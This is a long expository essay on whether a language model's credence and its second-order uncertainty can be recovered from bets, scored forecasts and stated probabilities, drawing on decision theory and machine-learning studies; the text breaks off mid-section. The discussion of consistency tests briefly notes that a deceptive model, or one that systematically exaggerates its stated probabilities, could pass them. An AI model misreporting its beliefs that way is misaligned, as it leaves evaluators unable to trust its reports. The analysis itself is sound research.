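# Can an AI Model's Beliefs and Its Confidence in Them Be Separately Identified from Behaviour?

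## Credence, second-order uncertainty and what identification means

A probability can rest on a lot of evidence or on none. Philosophers, statisticians and economists therefore distinguish how probable an agent takes a proposition to be from how settled that probability is. Decision theorists have long asked whether an observer can recover both from behaviour. The same problem now arises for large language models, which will give a percentage for almost any question.

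Suppose someone asks two language models for the probability that a coin will land heads on its next toss, and both answer 50%. The first model has good evidence that the coin is close to fair, while the second knows only that it has two sides. We can represent each model's beliefs about the coin's bias, meaning its long-run share of heads, as a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that is higher where the model considers the bias more likely to lie. The beta distributions are a standard family of such curves. The height of Beta(a, b) at bias p is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. Suppose the first model has Beta(50, 50), a narrow hump around 0.5 with about 95% of its area between 0.40 and 0.60, and the second has Beta(1, 1), a flat line that treats every bias as equally likely. An agent that started with Beta(1, 1) and then saw 49 heads and 49 tails would arrive at Beta(50, 50).

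The mean of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b), which is 0.5 for both models. The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, is ab/[(a + b)²(a + b + 1)], which is about 0.0025 for the first model and 0.083 for the second, more than thirty times as much. The two models still give the same answer, because the probability each assigns to heads on one toss is the mean of its curve. Whether a real language model contains anything that works like such a curve is a separate question. Here we assume it does and consider what would show in its behaviour.

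An agent's credence in a proposition is the single probability it assigns to that proposition. Second-order uncertainty is how unsettled that probability is. A definite credence can come with high second-order uncertainty. In *Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) observed that a person may be sure that the probability of heads on the first toss of a penny is one half and still be convinced that it is a trick penny that always falls the same way. That person's distribution over the penny's chance of heads has half its mass at 0 and half at 1, so its mean is 0.5 and its variance is 0.25, the largest possible.

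### The weight of evidence and three ways to represent it

The economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) gave this difference its classic name, "weight", in *A Treatise on Probability*. He compared two urns. One holds black and white balls in equal numbers. The other holds them in an unknown proportion, and each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing white is one half in both cases, but the argument for that number has more weight in the first. Keynes argued that new relevant evidence can raise or lower a probability but always adds weight. He was unsure how much the idea mattered in practice.

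Later writers formalized this intuition, and three of their representations matter here. The most direct is a second-order distribution, like the two beta curves. It is a probability distribution over the possible values of a probability, and its mean is the credence.

A second approach uses a set of probability functions, called a credal set, instead of a curve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) likens it to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. The range from the lowest to the highest probability in the set is the probability interval. For a coin that the agent knows to be fair, the set contains only 0.5. For a coin of unknown bias, it may run from 0 to 1. This commits the agent to less than the flat curve Beta(1, 1) does, because the flat curve gives a probability of exactly one tenth to a bias below 0.1. An agent with a flat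 curve over the bias also has a lopsided curve over the chance of two heads in a row, with half the mass below one quarter. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses credal sets to decide whether a language model should answer at all.

Resilience, an idea that the encyclopedia traces to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, is how little a credence moves when relevant evidence arrives. An ordinary probability function already contains this information in its probabilities conditional on that evidence, so measuring resilience requires no curve or set. People who think that a rational agent has one precise probability for everything therefore tend to favour resilience. But resilience alone gives an agent no reason to prefer a bet on the familiar coin to the same bet on the unfamiliar one, and many people have that preference.

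None of these measures quite captures Keynes's weight. In his example, a quantity might be 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, and new evidence rules out 6 and 7. This increases both the weight and the spread. The encyclopedia gives a similar objection to using the width of an interval to measure weight. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the agent has gained evidence but may still have a wide interval. A finding about a model's second-order uncertainty therefore does not necessarily show how much the model has learned.

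### Two meanings of "confidence"

In everyday English, confidence in an estimate suggests that the estimate is well founded. In machine learning, the word usually means the probability that a specific answer is correct. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way, and defines uncertainty as the dispersion of belief over all possible answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that a model should faithfully report the probability that it is correct. Psychologists often use the word in the same way. According to *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*, the leading theory of human confidence equates it with the probability that a decision is right, though experimental support for the theory is mixed.

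Confidence in this sense is a credence in the proposition "my answer is correct". It cannot distinguish the two coins, because if each model has to guess and guesses heads, each has a confidence of 0.5. The dispersion over the two possible answers is also the same, at one bit of entropy, the maximum for two outcomes.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the two meanings can be hard to tell apart in practice. It put 200 four-option questions to 15 models and asked for an answer and the probability that it was right. Fifty of the questions concerned facts that nobody could know without direct access, such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026. The models tended to give 25% on these. A model that knows a card comes from a well-shuffled pack should also put 25% on hearts. That model would know the chances and the model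 asked about the kiosk would not, yet both would report the same number. The stronger models picked the right option on the unknowable questions far more than 25% of the time, so their 25% may have been closer to a conventional way of writing "I don't know" than to an estimate.

One distinction from machine learning does come close to second-order uncertainty. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how language models express doubt, describes Bayesian methods that split uncertainty into a part due to randomness or noise in the data and a part due to ignorance of the best model, which more training data can usually reduce. The coins allow an exact split. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the variance of the next toss is 0.25 for any agent with a credence of one half. This variance is the sum of two parts, the average variance of the toss given the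 coin's bias and the variance of the bias itself. Ignorance of the bias accounts for 1% of the total under Beta(50, 50), a third of it under Beta(1, 1), and all of it for Savage's trick penny.

### Why stop at the second order?

Savage observed that people feel "sure" of some probabilities and "unsure" of others, and that when their opinions conflict they give up the unsure ones. He complained that his own theory could not make this distinction precise. He was tempted to use second-order probabilities, which are probabilities about probabilities, but he thought the difficulties insurmountable. The first, which he credited to Max Woodbury, is that an agent with a distribution over the probability of an event can always take its average. This "composite" probability does everything the original probability did, so the extra layer adds nothing. The second is that if an agent can be unsure of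 its probabilities, it can also be unsure of its second-order probabilities, and so on in an infinite regress.

The economists Denti and Pomatto acknowledge in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* that if a second-order distribution measures an agent's confidence in its own opinions, it is hard to see what evidence could elicit it, and there is no clear reason to stop at two levels. They instead treat each first-order probability function as a possible law governing the world, and the second-order distribution as a belief about which law is true. A belief about a coin's bias, for example, is an ordinary belief about the coin, so an agent can bet on it, and a long run of tosses would settle the bet. Denti and Pomatto formally require that some observable feature of the world reveal, with probability one, which law holds. They also prove that, under their axioms, an agent's choices uniquely determine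 the second-order distribution.

On this reading, the hierarchy stops when there are no more facts to be unsure about. If different mints make coins with different biases, uncertainty about which mint made a coin might justify a third level. For bets on that one coin, averaging over the possible mints reduces the third level to a single probability distribution over the bias.

Denti and Pomatto also offer a version without laws. The agent has one predictive probability but "is not confident about it", and the second level represents the missing information that would make the agent sure. Their example is a policy maker who wonders whether a new virus will cause an epidemic. The probability depends on factors such as the reproduction number and the infectious period, and deciding which factors to include takes judgement.

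This version suits language models better, since most of the questions people ask them have no repeatable chance process behind them. But the second-order distribution now depends on which missing information one has in mind. A photograph of the Madrid kiosk would settle whether it was green. Relative to the photograph, any agent with credence c that the kiosk was green therefore has a second-order distribution with all its mass at 0 and 1 and a variance of c(1 − c), however much it knows about Madrid. Relative to a survey of the city's kiosks, two agents with the same credence could have very different second-order distributions. Anyone asking how unsettled a model's probability is therefore has to specify which law or information the model is unsure about.

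A narrower form of Woodbury's objection also holds. An agent that weighs outcomes by their probabilities bets on a single toss using only the composite probability, so any behavioural evidence of second-order uncertainty has to come from something other than such bets.

### Identification and observational equivalence

In econometrics, *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) defines identification in terms of what one could learn from unlimited data of a given kind and a set of assumptions about how those data arise. Two values of an unknown quantity are observationally equivalent if, under the assumptions, both could produce the same data. The quantity is identified if no two different values are observationally equivalent. *A general theory of identification* (2020) states this condition in its usual statistical form, which requires the map from values of the quantity to distributions of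 data to be one-to-one.

A medical example shows how much the assumptions matter. Suppose that half of a large group of patients take a drug, and that 70% of them recover, against 50% of the rest. If a coin flip decided who took the drug, the difference of 20 percentage points is its average effect. If the patients chose for themselves, the drug may do nothing, because healthier people may have been more willing to take it. Both explanations fit the records equally well, and adding more patients would not show which is right. Nobody observed how the treated patients would have done without the drug, or the untreated patients with it. But even if those unseen recovery rates could be anything from 0 to 100%, the average effect must lie between −40 and +60 percentage points. Lewbel calls such a quantity set identified, meaning that the data exclude some of its values without singling one out.

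The same reasoning applies to the coins. Suppose an observer sees only the stated probability of heads and assumes that each model honestly reports the mean of its second-order distribution. Credence is then identified, since a different credence would produce a different report. The second-order distribution is only set identified, because a report of 50% fits every distribution with a mean of 0.5, from certainty that the coin is fair to certainty that it is a trick one. Its variance could be anything from 0 to 0.25. This is the widest range any report allows, whereas a report of 99% would limit the variance to at most 0.0099. Repeating the question would not help, since both models would answer 50% every time. To narrow the set of distributions, the observer needs to see another kind of behaviour or make a stronger assumption.

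Several kinds of behavioural evidence are available. An agent can bet on one toss of a coin or make a forecast that earns a score. It can name separate prices at which it would buy and sell a bet, or choose between a prize that depends on the coin and the same prize at a known chance. It can also bet on several tosses of the same coin, revise its credence after seeing one, or pay to see one. With language models, unlike human subjects, researchers can also observe the probabilities the output layer assigns to each possible next token, and how much the answers vary when the same question is asked many times. Language models will also state a probability interval if asked.

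Each of these needs its own assumptions to bear on the two coins. For example, an agent that avoids the unfamiliar coin must have an unsettled probability and also dislike betting on such probabilities, and we cannot tell from the refusal alone how much each contributes. In language models, different kinds of behaviour may also not express a single underlying state. Hu and colleagues report that a model will correctly repeat a probability of 0.7 for heads if the prompt supplies it, but that the internal probabilities from which it samples its simulated tosses do not match that number.

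## What a single bet or scored forecast reveals

The simplest evidence of this kind is one bet on a single coin toss, or one forecast scored after the coin lands. Either can reveal an agent's credence if the observer assumes something about how much the agent values the prizes. But it can't show how unsettled that credence is, at least for an expected-utility agent, which ranks options by probability-weighted value and uses one probability for each event.

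### From a price to a probability

Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s both proposed measuring an agent's probabilities by the bets it will accept. In de Finetti's version, the agent names one price for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and somebody else then decides whether the agent buys or sells at that price. If every extra dollar is worth the same to the agent, the ticket is worth c dollars to an agent with credence c in heads. The agent names c because at a higher price it might have to buy the ticket for more than it is worth to the agent, and at a lower price it might have to sell it for less. Both of our models name 50 cents.

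Prices for related tickets must also be consistent with each other. An agent that quotes 60 cents for heads and 50 cents for tails can be made to pay $1.10 for a pair of tickets that is certain to return $1. De Finetti proved that a set of prices fits some probability function if and only if no combination of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes grading the probabilities that language models state by the largest sure loss per dollar of total stakes. Here the sure loss is 10 cents on $2 of stakes, so the grade is 5 cents, which can be calculated without knowing how the coin landed. But coherence, the absence of a sure loss, is too weak a test for our purpose, because a model that quotes 50 cents on each side of every coin is coherent whatever it knows about the coins.

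Prices in money also misstate an agent's probabilities when money has diminishing value. An agent to whom a lost dollar matters more than a won one will pay less than 50 cents for an even chance of a dollar and ask more than 50 cents to sell it, so there is no single price at which it would both buy and sell. Savage's theorem avoids this problem by starting from preferences among acts, where an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. An agent that would rather win a prize if it rains than if a coin lands heads treats rain as more probable, however much it values the prize. Given enough events to compare, such as the possible results of a long run of coin tosses, these rankings determine a probability for each event. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy his axioms acts as if it maximized expected utility with a single probability function. That function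 is unique if the utility of a consequence is the same in every state.

The matching probability is a quicker way to find the same number. It is the known chance q at which an agent is indifferent between receiving a prize with probability q and receiving the same prize if the event occurs. Suppose the prize has utility u and no prize has utility 0. If the agent's credence in the event is c, the first option is worth qu and the second is worth cu. These are equal when q = c, for any positive u.

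A scored forecast can take the place of a bet. Under the Brier score, an agent that reports r incurs a penalty of (1 − r)² if the event occurs and r² if it does not. For an agent with credence c, the expected penalty is

c(1 − r)² + (1 − c)r² = (r − c)² + c(1 − c).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when r = c. Reporting c is therefore the only report that minimizes the expected penalty, which makes the Brier score a strictly proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened, is also strictly proper. The incentive to be honest is weak when the report is already close to c, though. An agent with credence 0.5 that reports 0.6 raises its expected Brier penalty only from 0.25 to 0.26. If the agent may value each extra unit of reward less than the last, an experimenter can let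 the score set its chance of winning a fixed prize. Economists call this a binarized scoring rule.

### What the prize is worth in each state

All these methods assume that a prize is worth the same to the agent whether or not the event occurs. Suppose agent A has a credence of 0.6 in the event and values a dollar equally either way. Agent B has a credence of 0.75 but values a dollar half as much if the event occurs as if it does not. When deciding on a bet, each agent weights a dollar in each case by its credence in that case times the dollar's value to it. The ratio of the weight if the event occurs to the weight if it does not is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for A and (0.75 × 0.5)/0.25 = 1.5 for B, so the two agents accept and refuse exactly the same bets.

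B therefore names a price of 60 cents for a $1 ticket on the event, because at that price its expected gain, 0.75 × 0.5 × $0.40, equals its expected loss, 0.25 × $0.60. Its matching probability is also 0.6. To B, the ticket is worth 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, while a known chance q of a dollar is worth q(0.375 + 0.25) = 0.625q, and the two are equal when q = 0.6. Scoring B's forecasts does not reveal its probability of 0.75 either. A penalty also matters half as much to B if the event occurs, so B minimizes its expected Brier penalty by reporting 0.6.

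*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) shows that an observer can replace an agent's probabilities with any others that give every state a positive probability. If the observer also multiplies the utility in each state by the old probability divided by the new one, the expected utility of every act stays the same. Even a complete record of the agent's choices among acts is therefore consistent with any credence strictly between 0 and 1.

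The credence inferred from a bet can be far from the bettor's actual credence. Tsakas describes a woman who does not know whether her paralysed husband will recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, her credence in his recovery must be 0.9. But she may value money far more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If it is worth 81 times as much to her in that case, her credence is 0.1. The economist Robert Aumann put a similar case to Savage, who replied that the problem was serious but that he would live with it until something better came along.

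Choices can show whether some utility function that ignores the state fits them, but not whether the agent really has that utility function. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that testing this takes additional data. A credence of 0.6 with equal stakes fits everything B does, but it is a false description of B. This doesn't matter for predicting B's next bet, but it does matter for judging B's honesty, because if B truthfully says "75%", its bets will seem to show that it is exaggerating.

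Few agents care how a coin lands, so it is easy to assume equal stakes for our two coins. It is harder to assume them for a bet on "my answer is correct". If training has given a model anything like a preference for being right, the same prize may be worth more or less to it when its answer is correct than when it is wrong.

### Separating credence from utility

Economists have tried to do better by collecting other kinds of choices. Karni, Schmeidler and Vind's *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (1983) adds the preferences an agent would have if the states had stipulated probabilities. It requires these to be consistent with the agent's actual preferences, and derives both probabilities and utilities from the two together. The observer could ask what A and B would each pay for the $1 ticket if the event had a probability of one half. A would pay 50 cents and B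 would pay 33 cents, which shows that a dollar is worth half as much to B when the event occurs as when it doesn't. B's actual price of 60 cents then implies a credence of 0.75. But nobody can settle a bet on a hypothetical probability, so the observer has to trust that the hypothetical choices reflect the utilities behind the real ones.

In 1990, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane used currencies to show how arbitrary it is to assume that a prize has the same value in every state. In a simplified version of their example, a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 150 yen tomorrow. An agent will pay the same for a ticket that returns one dollar if the rate is 100 as for a ticket that returns one dollar if the rate is 150. An observer who assumes that the value of a dollar is constant infers a credence of 0.5 in each rate. But 100 yen are worth a dollar at the first rate and two thirds of a dollar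 at the second, so the agent will pay 1.5 times as much for a ticket that returns 100 yen at the first rate as for one that returns 100 yen at the second. An observer who assumes that the value of a yen is constant therefore infers credences of 0.6 and 0.4 from the same preferences. An observer who sees only the agent's choices has no reason to prefer one assumption to the other.

Other proposals use events that the agent can influence, or choices that it makes after receiving different pieces of information. Tsakas instead asks about something else, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial with an even chance of receiving the drug or a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which he took, so bets can reveal her conditional credences about the drug. Her credence that he had the drug is 0.8 if he recovers and 0.4 if he does not. If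 x is her overall credence in recovery, then 0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) must equal 0.5, the known chance that he received the drug, so x = 0.25. Her joint credence in recovery and the placebo is therefore 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, and her credence in recovery given the placebo, which is the same as her credence in recovery without a trial, is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1.

The method works only if she has no stake in the drug apart from her husband's health, accepts the stated odds of the trial, and thinks the placebo does nothing. It also fails if she thinks the drug does nothing, because her two conditional credences would then be equal and any x would fit. Tsakas compares choosing a proxy to choosing an instrumental variable in statistics, where a researcher replaces one assumption with another that is easier to defend.

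Another approach is to use only ordinary choices and work out how much a finite number of them can show. Andrews recommends a test that Echenique and Saito published in 2015. Suppose an agent divides a budget between claims that pay $1 on heads and claims that pay $1 on tails, at prices that vary from round to round. Assume that an extra dollar never becomes more valuable as the agent gets richer and that, at any given level of wealth, it is worth the same on heads as on tails. If the agent buys more heads claims than tails claims when heads claims cost 1.4 times as much, it must put the odds of heads at 1.4 to 1 or higher. If it buys more tails claims when heads claims cost 1.6 times as much, it must put those odds at 1.6 to 1 or lower. Together, these choices place its credence in heads between 0.58 and 0.62. If it had instead bought more heads claims at a price ratio of 2 and more tails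 claims at a ratio of 1, no credence would be consistent with both choices.

Echenique and Saito's condition extends this reasoning to any number of states and rounds, and a linear program can check it. Choices pass exactly when some credence and some utility function of this type would produce them. The test therefore gives evidence about whether a model has anything like a credence, but B would pass it, and the bounds would close in on 0.6. The test can detect stakes that change the shape of the utility function from one state to another, but not stakes that only change its scale. A failure is also hard to interpret, because a dislike of unsettled probabilities could cause it. As of August 2026, Andrews had found no published test of this kind on a language model's choices.

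### Why only the mean matters

Suppose now that the observer has somehow dealt with the problem of stakes and wants to learn the second-order distribution as well. Let Q be the agent's distribution over the coin's bias θ, with mean m. A bet on one toss gives the agent a consequence with utility a if the coin lands heads and one with utility b if it lands tails. If the agent knew the bias, it would value the bet at θa + (1 − θ)b. Averaging over Q gives

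E[θa + (1 − θ)b] = ma + (1 − m)b.

The spread of Q doesn't affect the bet's expected value, because the bet's value is a straight-line function of the bias and so its average depends only on the average bias. That average is Woodbury's "composite" probability. The equation also holds when the stakes are unequal, since a and b can include any value the agent places on heads or tails.

A risk-averse agent will bet as much on the unfamiliar coin as on the familiar one if its credence in heads is the same for both. Suppose an agent has $100, its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, and it may stake any amount on heads at odds of 3 to 2, so that a $10 stake wins $15. With a credence of one half, it will stake a sixth of its wealth, or $16.67, whether its distribution is Beta(50, 50), Beta(1, 1) or the one for Savage's trick penny. Risk aversion is a response to the spread of the payoffs, and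 the payoffs from one toss are equally spread in all three cases.

An observer who offers a thousand bets on the same toss at different odds will learn the agent's credence very precisely, but the second-order distribution will remain only set identified. The observer can narrow it further only if the agent departs from expected utility or the observations extend beyond that one toss.

### Scoring the whole curve

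Asking for only one number may be the problem. An observer could instead ask the agent to report its entire second-order distribution, and set the penalty so that an honest report does best. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) examines whether any penalty can do this for a machine-learning system that reports a distribution over probabilities and then sees one outcome.

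Let L(R, heads) and L(R, tails) be the penalties for reporting a curve R. By the same averaging as before, an agent whose distribution is Q with mean m expects a penalty of

m × L(R, heads) + (1 − m) × L(R, tails).

The expected penalty depends on Q only through its mean, m. Take two different distributions, Q₁ and Q₂, with the same mean. Any reported curve then has the same expected penalty under both. No rule can therefore make Q₁ the better report for an agent that believes Q₁ and Q₂ the better report for an agent that believes Q₂, as a strictly proper rule must. The argument works for any loss function and any type of report, including a probability interval or a remark such as "I am very sure of this 50%".

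One natural penalty for reports about the two coins is the average Brier score of a bias drawn at random from the reported curve. For a curve with a mean of 0.5, this is 0.25 plus the curve's variance, whichever way the coin lands. The penalty is 0.2525 for Beta(50, 50) and 0.333 for Beta(1, 1). The model with no information about its coin therefore gets a lower penalty by reporting the narrow curve, and a lower one still, 0.25, by claiming certainty that the coin is fair.

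Rewarding spread doesn't correct this, because the two models have the same incentives however the observer scores their reports. If the observer subtracts twice the variance from the penalty, the score favours wide curves over narrow ones with the same mean, and both models will report that they have Savage's trick penny. If the observer subtracts the variance only once, the penalty becomes the Brier score of the mean, which gives both models a reason to report a curve with a mean of 0.5 but no reason to choose one such curve over another.

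A scoring rule is merely proper if no report beats the honest one but some may tie with it. Bengs and colleagues also state a theorem that even these rules do not exist under either of two sets of conditions, which they describe as "not entirely exhaustive". This theorem seems too strong. One set requires the loss to be nearly continuous, and to be lower for one curve than another exactly when the first gives the actual outcome a higher mean probability. For a coin, the Brier score of the mean meets both requirements and is proper. This doesn't affect the result that no strictly proper rule exists, which needs no such conditions.

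They suggest that the underlying problem is that the system reports a distribution over probabilities, but the observer compares it with an outcome. If an observer could measure the coin's bias and score the curve against that, the logarithmic score would be strictly proper, because the bias would then be an ordinary outcome. The model with the flat curve would expect a penalty of 0 for reporting that curve and about 28 for reporting the narrow one, Beta(50, 50). The model with the narrow curve would expect a penalty of about −1.6 for reporting its own curve and 0 for reporting the flat one. Each model would therefore minimise its expected penalty by reporting its own curve.

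### What such losses do in training

The result matters for machine learning because researchers have trained many systems to output second-order distributions by minimizing losses on single outcomes, an approach usually called evidential deep learning. In an earlier paper, *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) worked out what several of these losses reward. When the loss is an average over the reported curve, as in the Brier example above, it is lowest when the curve puts all its mass on the observed frequency, however small the sample. A system that minimizes this loss will report complete certainty that a coin's bias is 0.7 after seeing 7 heads in 10 tosses, just as it would after 7,000 heads in 10,000.

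The usual remedy is to add a penalty for departing from a flat curve, multiplied by a constant λ that the designer chooses. Bengs and colleagues simulated this method for a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 5% of the time. They measured the spread of the best-scoring curve by its entropy over a thousand bins, which ranges from 0 for complete certainty to about 10 for a flat curve.

| λ | Fair coin, 10 tosses | Fair coin, 100,000 tosses | 5% coin, 100,000 tosses |
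|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

After 10 tosses, the system can appear to know everything or nothing about the coin, depending on λ. The right value of λ depends on the coin. After 100,000 tosses of the fair coin, a Bayesian who began with a flat curve would have an entropy of about 2.7, which λ = 0.5 reproduces. For the 5% coin, the Bayesian's entropy would be about 1.5, but λ = 0.5 still gives 2.7. A designer could therefore choose λ correctly only by already knowing roughly what the system was supposed to learn.

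Neural networks show the same behaviour. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues trained small networks to output the two parameters of a beta distribution, using artificial data with known true chances. They trained some networks to minimize the loss of the distribution's mean. This loss is the same for Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50), since both have a mean of 0.5. When the researchers trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples from different random starting points, the parameters varied widely. They trained other networks to minimize the loss averaged over the distribution. The parameters of these networks were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data, so the distributions were still narrowing towards a single point.

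To judge how wide the curves should have been, Jürgens and colleagues trained an ordinary network on each of 100 fresh samples of data and used the scatter of the predictions as the reference. The second-order networks' curves were far from matching it, with or without a penalty on narrow curves. The researchers acknowledge that the outputs can still be useful for ranking, for instance to flag inputs unlike anything in the training data. Such a network may give a wider curve for an unfamiliar coin than for a familiar one, but the width itself does not measure anything the network believes.

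### Attempts to get round the result

*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) discusses distillation, which avoids the impossibility result by training the system to match a target distribution instead of scoring its report against an outcome. A standard measure of the difference between two distributions is zero only when they are identical, so the system does best by reporting the target exactly. But someone has to supply the target, for example by training many networks and recording how much they disagree. The system then learns to reproduce that disagreement, so its report is evidence more about the other networks than about its own state.

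Other recent work tries to check reported uncertainty after the fact, over many cases. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) notes that a predictor whose probabilities match the observed frequencies will treat two groups of cases identically if both have a mean probability of one half. It therefore requires a variance alongside each probability, and calibration strong enough that users can interpret the variance as ignorance.

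*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a standard called epistemic calibration. Among all the cases for which a model reports a particular curve, the event should occur as often as the curve's mean implies. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which pools all the cases whose curves have the same mean. If the event occurs more often than that mean when the curve is narrow and less often when it is wide, the two errors can cancel in the pool, but the model would still fail Hoarau's standard. Hoarau also states the condition in terms of variance. The curve's variance should equal the expected squared distance between the observed frequency and a probability drawn from the curve. The two are equal whenever the curve's mean is correct, whatever its width. A model that reported Beta(1, 1) for a thousand coins would pass even if it had conclusive evidence that they were fair,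 and so would one that reported Beta(50, 50) with no evidence about the coins, provided about half of them landed heads. Hoarau proves that when a model meets the standard, the spread of its curves carries no information about the outcome beyond what the mean already gives.

Knowing the true chances helps more. If a system predicts the mean of its curve, missing the true chance adds, on average, the squared distance between the two to its Brier score. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) shows that for a Bayesian system, the expected value of this extra loss is the variance of the curve. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) proves more generally that under any strictly proper scoring rule, the expected extra loss is zero only when the curve is a single point, and never falls when the curve spreads out around the same mean.

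An observer can therefore check the variance. The flat curve implies an average squared miss of 0.083, and Beta(50, 50) implies 0.0025. The observer can compare these values with the actual average across many coins whose biases are known. But this checks how wide the curve should be, which may differ from how unsettled the model is. For example, a model with no information about coins that always answered 50% would have no misses if every coin in the test happened to be fair.

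True chances are also hard to obtain outside artificial examples. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* approximates them with data such as APPA-REAL, a collection of face photographs, each with many people's guesses of the person's age. It treats the spread of guesses about one photograph as a known distribution. Collecting many guesses about one photograph is like tossing the same coin many times, and even a second toss is enough to give our two models different incentives.

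## Whether language models' reports and choices reflect one credence

So far we have assumed an agent that has a credence and acts on it, but a language model may not be like that. It may write "50%" in one conversation and turn down a bet in another, and the two outputs may not have a common source. If they don't, there is no credence to identify, and it makes little sense to ask how settled it is. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have looked for a common source by comparing models' stated probabilities with their decisions.

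### What a stated probability has to explain

Checking whether each decision is the best one given the model's stated probability requires knowing the model's utility function. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses two tests that work for any utility function.

They assume a "near-rational" agent that sees some facts about a case, forms a belief about an unknown state, and picks each action with some probability. The choice probabilities maximize expected utility minus a penalty that depends only on those probabilities. One such penalty yields an agent that usually, but not always, picks the better option. Another grows as the agent departs from a default policy, much like the penalty developers often use when they train language models. The utility can depend in any way on the action and the true state, so the agent may value a dollar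 less if the event occurs. But the utility can't depend on the other facts of the case, because then any pattern of choices could be explained by a preference for acting that way in those cases, without any beliefs.

The facts of a case affect this agent's choice only through its belief. Among cases where it has the same belief, its choices therefore vary only by chance and cannot be related to the truth. Suppose a model states a 30% probability of disease for each of 200 patients and diagnoses the disease in half of them. If 40% of the patients it diagnosed have the disease, compared with 20% of the others, the model must have used information that its stated 30% left out. No utility function could explain the difference, because diagnosing a sick patient and diagnosing a healthy one have the same expected utility when the agent's belief about both is the same.

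The other test checks whether choices move in the right direction as the stated probability rises. With two actions, the model should diagnose the disease more often. With a third action, such as deferring, the right direction is less obvious. Yamin and colleagues therefore use a linear program to search for a set of values, one for each action, that represent how much better the action is if the patient has the disease than if not. The model passes if, for some set of values, the average value of its chosen actions never falls as the stated probability rises.

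They prove that no other test of such data could show more. If a model passes both tests, some near-rational agent that really held the stated probabilities would produce the same reports, decisions and outcomes. The model itself need not be such an agent, and they acknowledge that a sophisticated deceiver could pass, but a very simple one could too. For example, a model that always reported the square root of its credence would say 50% when its credence was 25% and 70% when it was 49%. Its report would contain all the information in its credence and rise whenever its credence did, so it would pass both tests. The tests can therefore show that a report omits information in the credence, but not that it consistently exaggerates the credence.

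Yamin and colleagues ran the tests on GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, using four medical tasks, each with 200 patients and five repetitions. The models estimated the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, diagnosed it, ruled it out or deferred. To measure how much information the stated probabilities left out, the researchers predicted whether each patient had the condition, first from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. The table gives the percentage by which adding the decision reduced the squared error.

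| Model | Heart disease | Crying child | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 30.1 | 15.2 |

In a separate statistical test, the decision carried extra information in all 16 combinations of model and task. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That conclusion is fair for fever and diabetes, but less so for heart disease, where even GPT-5 with high reasoning left out a noticeable amount of information. The models did better on the test of direction. Nine combinations clearly passed the strict version, six were consistent with a weaker version, and only Llama on the fever task failed.

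The researchers also told the models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error, a strictly proper rule. The answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original question, while Llama's changed more. Either the two stronger models were already reporting what they would report under a proper score, or a score described in a prompt gives them no real incentive.

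### One number behind sixteen answers

A stated probability is only one of a model's outputs, and it may be a noisy measure of whatever drives the others. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) therefore ask models many questions about each case and test whether a single hidden number can account for all the answers. They point out that honesty evaluations such as MASK already assume models have beliefs of this kind.

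The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. The model had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, or whether the average outcome of a social science experiment was higher in one condition than in the other. It was given 16 prompts for each case. In three of them, it had to give a probability, once as a number, once as a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and once as one of five ranges. In another, it had to make a decision, such as whether to screen the patient, without being told the stakes.

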